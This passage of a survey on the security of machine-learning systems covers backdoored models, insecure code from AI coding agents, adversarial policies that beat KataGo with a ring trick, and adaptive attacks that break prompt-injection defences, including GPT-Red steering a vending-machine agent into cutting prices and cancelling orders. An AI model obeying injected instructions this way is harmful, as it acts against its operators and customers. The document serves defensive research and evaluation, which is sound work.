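- The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company trained the model as agreed. This works if the bank is buying only computing power, but not if it also needs the company's expertise.
- The bank could train the model a little further and hope to disrupt the backdoor. But a dishonest company can convert any network into an equivalent one that the usual training method leaves completely unchanged.
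- The bank could average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each application. This helps only against backdoors that need smaller changes than the bank's own, and a company that knows the bank's method can plan for it.

Goldwasser later co-wrote *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which takes another approach and avoids querying the model on the attacker's input. Suppose the right answers follow a linear function f. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, so the defender can pick r at random, query the model on x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. With suitable arithmetic, each query looks random by itself, so an attacker's carefully chosen x doesn't trigger the backdoor. The paper proves that methods of this kind can remove backdoors if the right answers have enough mathematical structure. Loan decisions probably lack such structure, since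 people train models largely for tasks whose answers they can't easily describe mathematically.

### Programs that work and can still be attacked

Language models also write ordinary programs, which researchers can score separately for correctness and security. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) did this with 392 tasks that ask for the *backend* of a web application, the part that runs on the server. They ran functional tests on each program and then tried to exploit it. They found that the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks, and that on average the exploits worked against around half of each model's correct programs.

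*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 186 features from real open-source projects. Human programmers had first written a vulnerable version of each feature and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention security. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, their best agent passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

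One of those solutions was a password-checking function for Django, a popular web framework. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Its answers were right, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames existed.

Newer models write working code far more often, but much of it is still insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file, or up to about 8,000 lines of a project. Both the vulnerable and the fixed versions of the original code had to pass the functional tests, so those tests could not detect the original flaw. The security tests replayed an attack that had to succeed against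 the vulnerable version and fail against the fixed one.

| Model | Works | Works and resists the attacks | Share of working programs that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

In one task, the agent had to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and noticed and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its program passed all 14 functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. The program read the files with a parser whose default setting creates any Java object that a file names, so an attacker could upload a file that ran code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe setting, and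 their programs passed the same functional tests and stopped the attacks.

These percentages don't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure in general, because the tasks come from places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones. Other benchmarks give much lower figures. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) repeated a small part of *BaxBench* and found exploits for 22 of 73 working programs, or 30%. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working programs in 94.2% of its attempts at 48 tasks, and programs that were also secure in 86.7%, so about 8% of its working programs were insecure.

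Thus, when a functional score is just above 90%, the share of insecure programs can be 8% or 72%, depending on the tasks. The security scores are also test scores and have the same limitation. Each benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so the true share of insecure programs could be higher than the measured share.

Part of the problem is that the original prompts didn't ask for security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of programs that worked and resisted the attacks rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, and every model they retested still failed to produce a secure, working program for most of the tasks.

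*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five models, including the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on C and C++ projects. All five produced working, secure code less often when the existing code around it was insecure.

### Whether higher accuracy at least helps

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for an attacker to exploit, but it isn't necessarily harder to attack. Since R(h) ≤ R_adv(h), a model that errs on 10% of ordinary inputs has a worst-case error of at least 10%. A low ordinary error is therefore necessary for a low worst-case error, but it isn't sufficient.

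Reducing the error rate on noisy copies of an input can be a slow way to make a model harder to attack. By Ford and colleagues' formula for linear models, cutting that rate from 1% to 0.01% moves the nearest error from a distance of 2.33σ to 3.72σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker then needs a change only 1.6 times as large, even though the error rate has fallen by a factor of 100.

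Accuracy and security sometimes move in opposite directions, as they did for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Kimi-K3 has the highest functional score in the table and the lowest share of secure programs. Its success on harder tasks doesn't explain the low share. On the 271 tasks where all six models wrote working programs, 17.3% of Kimi-K3's were secure, compared with 24.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has by far the lowest functional score.

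A better model can also produce more insecure programs because more of its programs work. Zhao and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in the same agent software. The share of tasks with a working, secure solution rose from 6.5% to 12.9%, but the share with a working, insecure solution also rose, from 11.8% to 24.2%. A user who keeps only the programs that pass the functional tests would end up with about twice as many vulnerable features with the newer model.

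Skill helps most where a vulnerability is also an ordinary programming mistake. In one task that Wu and colleagues describe, the secure program had to stop when a list was empty instead of reading past its end. Five of the six models included this check, since a careful programmer would write the loop that way even without considering an attacker. In another task, the program had to fetch a file from an address that the user supplied. All six models wrote code that would also read the server's private files if the address pointed to them. The task description did not rule this out, and the code worked for every ordinary address, so a programmer would have to consider what a hostile user might type to see the problem.

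Improving a model's average performance doesn't necessarily prepare it for an attacker. Even Go programs that beat human champions can lose to weak players who know which flaws to exploit.

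## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is perhaps the cleanest test of whether very good average performance also brings good worst-case performance, because a strong program should be at least as likely to be secure there as in any other domain. The rules define exactly who has won, whereas nobody can write down exactly what a frog looks like for an image classifier. The rules also limit the attacker to legal moves, and the programs already train against an opponent, much as they will play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs play far better than any human, while image classifiers struggle to surpass people.

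In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo learns and plays

Most of this research attacks KataGo, a program that David Wu published in 2019. Its code and parameters are public, and it plays far better than any professional. Wu explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and returns the most plausible next moves, along with each player's chance of winning. The program then looks ahead by trying a promising move, running the network on the new position, trying the likely replies, and so on. Each step that adds a position to this search is a *visit*, so the number of visits per move measures how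 much KataGo searches.

KataGo learns by *self-play*, playing a huge number of games against itself. The network plays better with search than alone, so training adjusts it to predict the moves that the search chose. The better network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Self-play can leave weaknesses in a Go program, even though each side gains by punishing the other's mistakes. An idealised version of self-play provably ends in a strategy no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and real self-play reaches very few of them. An opponent with the same blind spot as the player will also rarely punish it.

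### Exploitability

The *exploitability* of a program measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let u(a, p) be the average result of opponent a against program p. If v is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly, then

exploitability of p = [maximum over a of u(a, p)] − v.

Exploitability takes a maximum over opponents, just as worst-case error takes a maximum over altered inputs. If each player takes black half the time, v is one half by symmetry. A perfect program then has an exploitability of 0, and a program that some opponent always beats has an exploitability of one half.

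Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, but any opponent gives a lower bound. If an opponent wins 95% of its games, for instance, the exploitability is at least 0.45.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to be that opponent. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, as anyone with a copy can, but had no access to the network's parameters. Those parameters stayed fixed, so KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats.

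The attacker was built much like KataGo, with a network and a search, and started from random parameters. It trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker with random parameters would lose nearly every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues began with an old, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they switched to a newer version or gave KataGo more search.

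The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in turn. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

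They repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker needed about 14% of KataGo's training computation and found an entirely different trick.

| KataGo's search per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but with any practical amount of search it still loses most of these games.

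The attacker loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This rules out the explanation that Wang and colleagues had simply trained a stronger program.

### The ring

The attacker builds a small group of stones, with just enough room to survive, in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. For most of this time KataGo could save the ring, but it plays elsewhere, and the attacker eventually captures the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

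Nobody is entirely sure why KataGo misjudges rings. Wu's explanation involves *eyes*, which are empty points that a group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Rings are so rare in self-play that a network can rely on such patterns and hardly ever lose as a result.

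According to Wu, people find these shapes confusing too, but they usually understand them once someone explains the idea. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

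### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

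Tseng and colleagues then examined three defences more thoroughly.

*Training on ring positions.* Researchers tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of the developers' training on ring positions. The original attacker never beat the defended program. After retraining, it won 92% of the time with a slight variation on the old trick, and the retraining took 8% of the computation used for the defence. The results varied with the version and the amount of search, measured in visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536. Another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

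Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

To defend KataGo, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Most of KataGo's games were still self-play, to preserve its ordinary skill. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost 42% of its games to the final one, even at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which had never played the defenders from earlier rounds, was trained with less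 than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply.

KataGo and most of its rivals used *convolutional* networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, while a ring can stretch across much of the board. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the top humans. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play instead.

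One encouraging result was that defending against any fixed attack, one that doesn't change in response to the defence, took relatively little computation. In the repeated rounds, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. Producing the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. (The much lower percentages above compare the computation used to train an attacker with all the computation used to train its victim, including years of ordinary self-play.) Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find faster ways to generate them.

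Wu is less hopeful. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings differ in their size, the number of empty points next to them, the eyes they contain and the groups they are fighting. These differences can combine in so many ways that the network will probably still get some combination wrong, however many examples the developers add. People seem to grasp the general idea from only a few examples.

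### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried to improve the network by alternating convolutional and transformer layers, so that it could handle both local fights and the whole board. On 24 recorded games from the ring attack, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with the mixed one. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and Tseng and colleagues had already found fixed attacks easy to resist. A stronger test would train a new attacker against the mixed network.

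In the summer of 2026, KataGo switched to a transformer-based design. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, adopted the new network and reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is a gain in ordinary strength, and finding out whether the network is also harder to exploit requires testing it against an attacker trained to exploit it.

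KataGo can also lose to people who play well. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. He won by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

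Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo with normal play. Pelrine, an amateur, used the ring to beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. They played different versions under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for differences in ordinary skill to explain.

### Whether KataGo was ever correct

If the specification is perfect play, KataGo was an incorrect program all along, and this was clear before anyone attacked it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo had to have weak spots, because Go is too complex to play perfectly. According to Wu, nobody has rigorously established what perfect play is even on a 7×7 board. A February 2026 update to KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board still changed the verdict on some lines of play from a draw to a win or a loss.

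So KataGo, unlike the program that left a password in memory, is not an example of a correct but insecure program. A Go program that played perfectly would also be secure, at least against opponents who can only make legal moves, because the specification already covers every such opponent. Under a weaker specification, such as always making a legal move, KataGo could count as correct and still lose to the ring, but people want a Go program to do more than follow the rules.

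The objection would explain losses to better players, but KataGo lost to a much worse one. Tseng and colleagues also asked for less than perfection. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a human wouldn't make and that takes a great deal of computation to exploit. None of their three defended programs met that standard.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the ring attack, goes further and concludes from such defeats that the programs shouldn't be called superhuman. Whether that's right depends on whether the word refers to typical games or to the worst ones. KataGo is superhuman in typical games. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse their games for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited its weakness to the ring attack.

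That record was not evidence that KataGo played correctly or that it was secure. Both claims cover every possible opponent, and ordinary opponents, including copies of KataGo, hardly ever steered a game towards a ring of stones.

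## How defences fare when the attacker can adapt

KataGo learned to resist fixed attacks fairly easily, but it kept losing to attackers that trained against its improved versions. Developers who protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection have a similar problem. They can test a defence on the attacks they know, but once they release it, attackers can study it and design new ones. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

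### Known attacks as a test set

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect attacks that worked on earlier models, run them against the defended model and report the *attack success rate*, the share that achieve their goal. Like test accuracy, this is an average over a fixed list, so it can be 0 even if an attack outside the list works every time. A filter that stored the listed attacks and blocked exact copies of them would get a perfect score, much like the lookup table that memorised CIFAR-10. Developers of real defences train and tune them on published attacks that resemble the ones in the benchmark, so a good score may show only that the defence stops attacks like those.

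Many published defences for image classifiers have failed when attackers adapted to them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making it hard for the standard attack to compute which small changes to an image would fool the classifier. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the defences' designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Researchers are now expected to try seriously to break their own defences before publishing them.

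Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this norm didn't carry over to language models, and that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. This is partly because strong tests are harder to run on text. With images, a standard algorithm that needs little computation finds attacks far better than any person could. With text, automated search is slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. Many researchers therefore tested defences with lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs given little computing power.

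### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tried to break twelve recent defences. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some use a separate *detector* to flag suspicious text, and some rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

The attackers had white-box access, black-box access that included the numerical scores behind the outputs, or black-box access to the outputs alone. They searched for attacks using gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, a program that repeatedly varied and selected prompts, and an online competition of more than 500 people. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because the models that usually grade such tests can also be fooled.

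The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Three defences against prompt injection show the size of the change. All three were tested on AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools to carry out tasks while reading material that may contain injections.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
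|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay it more attention | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |

The low figures correctly describe how these defences perform against AgentDojo's own attacks, but they are almost no guide to how the defences perform against other attacks. Competition participants also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

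A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, something it read probably caused them. The automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of how MELON works and 76% of the time without any information about it, so hiding the design would help a little but would not stop most attacks.

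PIGuard, the most resistant detector, still let through 71% of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having anyway, since they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers. They also warn against using these numbers to rank the twelve defences, because they tested each defence using the test from its original paper.

People were still better attackers than the automated search. On a selection of scenarios that both tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors in all of them. That comparison somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, because a scenario counted as a human success if any one of several hundred people succeeded.

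### Training the attacker and the defender together

The results for MetaSecAlign suggest that training on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection. Nasr and colleagues note that, with images, training produced meaningful robustness only when new attacks on the model were generated as it learned, and that this training protected only against the kinds of attack generated. OpenAI has since tried something similar with language models on a very large scale.

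*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that trains against a group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward when its injection succeeds, and a defender earns one when it resists and finishes the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, and the defenders then learn from these harder examples. The attacker tended to settle on a few tricks when it faced only one defender, but with several it learned to look for the weaknesses of each. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

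GPT-Red can change only one piece of material that the defender reads, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, and it can query the defender only a limited number of times. But it has more information than most real attackers, since it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response to a trial attack.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested the model in several ways.

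| Test of GPT-5.6 | Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of tasks left out of training | Fixed | It resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-Red attacks it in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Adaptive | Attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | Fixed | It resisted all of them |

The perfect score in the last row is the weakest evidence of the three, because people wrote those attacks against older models. The first row also uses a list of attacks, but a harder one. For part of it, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks make a score of 100% impossible on some of these tests.

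The second row is the most informative, because GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6, see what happened and revise the attack. The older the OpenAI model, the worse it did in the same exercise. These results are good evidence that the training worked, and GPT-5.6 did much better against adaptive attacks than any of the twelve earlier defences.

GPT-Red's test of GPT-5.6 was still milder than the one KataGo failed. The Go researchers trained a new attacker against each finished defender, whereas GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and only queried GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had also learned from GPT-Red's attacks before the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider, and describe robustness as "far from solved".

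GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes orders, sets prices and talks to customers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### Agents that browse the web

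Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, reported much worse results for defences in November. They built mock-ups of ten real websites and added deceptive pop-ups. They tested eleven defences on an agent that reads both the screen and the page's code, and ten of those on a second agent that sees only the screen. An attack counted as successful if the agent downloaded a file, typed something into a fake login page or granted a permission before the defence intervened.

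The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but not its parameters. It could try at most ten versions of each page, and it revised them using an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attacks succeeded against both agents about 92% of the time on average.

The results for the fixed pages already averaged 81% for the first agent and 78% for the second, so most of the defences had failed before any attacker adapted to them. The adaptive attack made a large difference only where a defence had been working.

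| Defence | What the agent sees | Success with fixed pages | Success with adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screen and code | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screen only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screen only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screen only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screen and code | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B | Screen and code | 87.0% | 92.0% |

Several of the same defences had reduced the success rate to nearly zero on an older benchmark, whose pop-ups state their harmful purpose openly. Most of the defences looked useless against the new fixed pages, even though those pages weren't designed to beat any particular defence.

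The agents in this study ran on the same small model that revised the attacks, and with no defence they fell for about 90% of the fixed pages. So the 92% doesn't apply to agents built on the strongest models, but it does show how little these add-on defences contribute when the underlying model is easily fooled.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one of the detectors, WARD-2B, on their attack pages, which cut the attack success rate on the fixed pages to 0% for both agents. But the detector's false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. A detector can easily reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking nearly everything, so the rate means little unless we also know how much ordinary work the defence disrupts.

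### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish some of these results in *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a browser agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on each of its prompt-injection tests, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

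These percentages depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
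| Claude Opus 5, the same test | 15 | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat, and those for the other two models come from The Decoder. The same version of Opus 4.6 looks perfectly secure in one row and badly exposed in another. Its 17.8% is also not comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the tests and the numbers of attempts both differ.

Even with no failures in 129 browser scenarios, the same calculation as for the chatbot filter gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure rate in similar scenarios, with 95% confidence.

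Laboratories also count successes in different ways. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In one of the experiments with GPT-Red's tools, Wallace and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if at least one attack worked. Their figure of less than 4% for GPT-5.6, however, is an average across attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten environments and succeeds once in each. The success rate is 1% if we count attempts and 100% if we count environments.

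Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is very hard to attack. If it's the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

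TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injection came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a customer can't tell from the comparison how many attempts it takes to break either model.

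Google argues for strong tests in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, noting that "weak attacks do little to inform us". Its own test attacks have to work across many different conversations that the attacker can't see. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tests Gemini continuously with adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) also found that training Gemini on automatically generated attacks lowered their success rate without much effect on its normal work. But according to VentureBeat, the system card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements, which don't show how often attacks still succeed. A rate that falls by half might have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%.

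### What an attack costs

One could object that these studies assume too strong an attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and in some tests their search program had access to a detector's confidence score, which a real service might hide. A company can also block an account after a few suspicious requests, and few people would spend days breaking into a shopping assistant.

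Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how hard they were to break. They point out that cryptography also relies on attacks needing too much computation, but those attacks would need more than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours has no such protection.

This is a fair answer to anyone who claims a success rate near zero. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to buy a defence, because one that takes a lot of work to break may be good enough when little is at stake. The company needs to know how many queries, how much computing power and how many hours of skilled work an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Nasr and colleagues left this question for later research.

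The other two studies give a rough idea of the resources an attacker needs. Fixed pages already worked against most of the web defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, so breaking those defences took almost no effort. Breaking even SnapGuard took only ten attempts and a small free model, so the objection about unlimited attackers doesn't apply to these defences. By contrast, the attacker used against GPT-5.6 required a training run that few organisations could afford, and most of its attempts failed.

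However, an attacker pays for the search only once and can then use the result many times. If finding an attack costs C, and it succeeds against a share s of N targets worth v each, the attacker makes a profit when

N · s · v > C.

If the search costs $10,000, the attack succeeds on 80% of targets and each victim yields $50, the attacker breaks even at 250 targets. A defence that makes the search ten times as expensive raises this to 2,500, which is a serious obstacle for someone attacking one company but not for someone attacking the users of a popular browser.

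How far one attack can spread therefore matters as much as the cost of finding it. Zhang and colleagues developed pages that worked against one model, then used them unchanged on agents built on two others, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Some attacks from an early version of GPT-Red transferred much less well because it had tailored them to one defender's weaknesses. A developer can also reduce N by quickly detecting and blocking an attack, which a test of the model alone wouldn't measure.

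### What a claim of robustness should state

A bare success rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. Compare "our agent resists 97% of prompt injections" with this invented example:

We tested our defence against attackers who knew its design, could edit one web page that the agent would read, and saw the agent's replies. They had 200 attempts in each of 500 scenarios and used an automated search that took about $5,000 and 300 hours of work by experienced people. In 3% of the scenarios, they got the agent to send private data to an outside address at least once. The agent had the same safeguards as the released product and wrongly refused 1% of ordinary tasks.

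The second version contains a threat model, so others can repeat the test or disprove the claim. It also includes the resources the attack requires and the burden the defence places on ordinary users.

How well a defence scores depends on what counts as a successful attack, which is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues found that SnapGuard let the agent that sees only the screen reach the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that involved one, but stopped it before it did anything there. SnapGuard therefore looks poor if reaching the page counts as a successful attack, and excellent on those runs if it doesn't. However, the same agent still downloaded files from other pop-ups, which needed only one click. The right definition depends on what the owner wants to protect and on whether the rest of the system limits the damage a deceived agent can do.

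Even the longer claim gives only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, and then to release them in a form that others can easily attack.

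## What can be proved about a trained model

Even if every known attack on a model fails, a better one may exist. A proof can rule that out for all attackers within a stated threat model. The two main guarantees of this kind for trained models are certified robustness and differential privacy. *Certified robustness* means that no change to an input within a given distance alters the model's answer. *Differential privacy* means that no single record in the training data has much influence on the trained model.

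Certified robustness and differential privacy are both hyperproperties because, like noninterference, they compare runs with each other. Certified robustness compares a model's answers on two nearby inputs, and differential privacy compares training on two nearly identical datasets. Neither refers to the right answer, so one can prove them without defining, for example, what a frog looks like. A model can therefore satisfy both and still be wrong.

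### Certified robustness

A classifier f is robust at an input x within radius r if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. For images, researchers usually scale each pixel value to between 0 and 1, then take the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A *certificate* is a proof that the formula holds for a particular x and r.

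The most direct way to prove robustness is to analyse the network itself. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace the sum with zero if it is negative. An exact verifier turns these calculations into constraints, adds the condition that the answer changes, and searches for a solution within the radius around x. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the model is robust at x.

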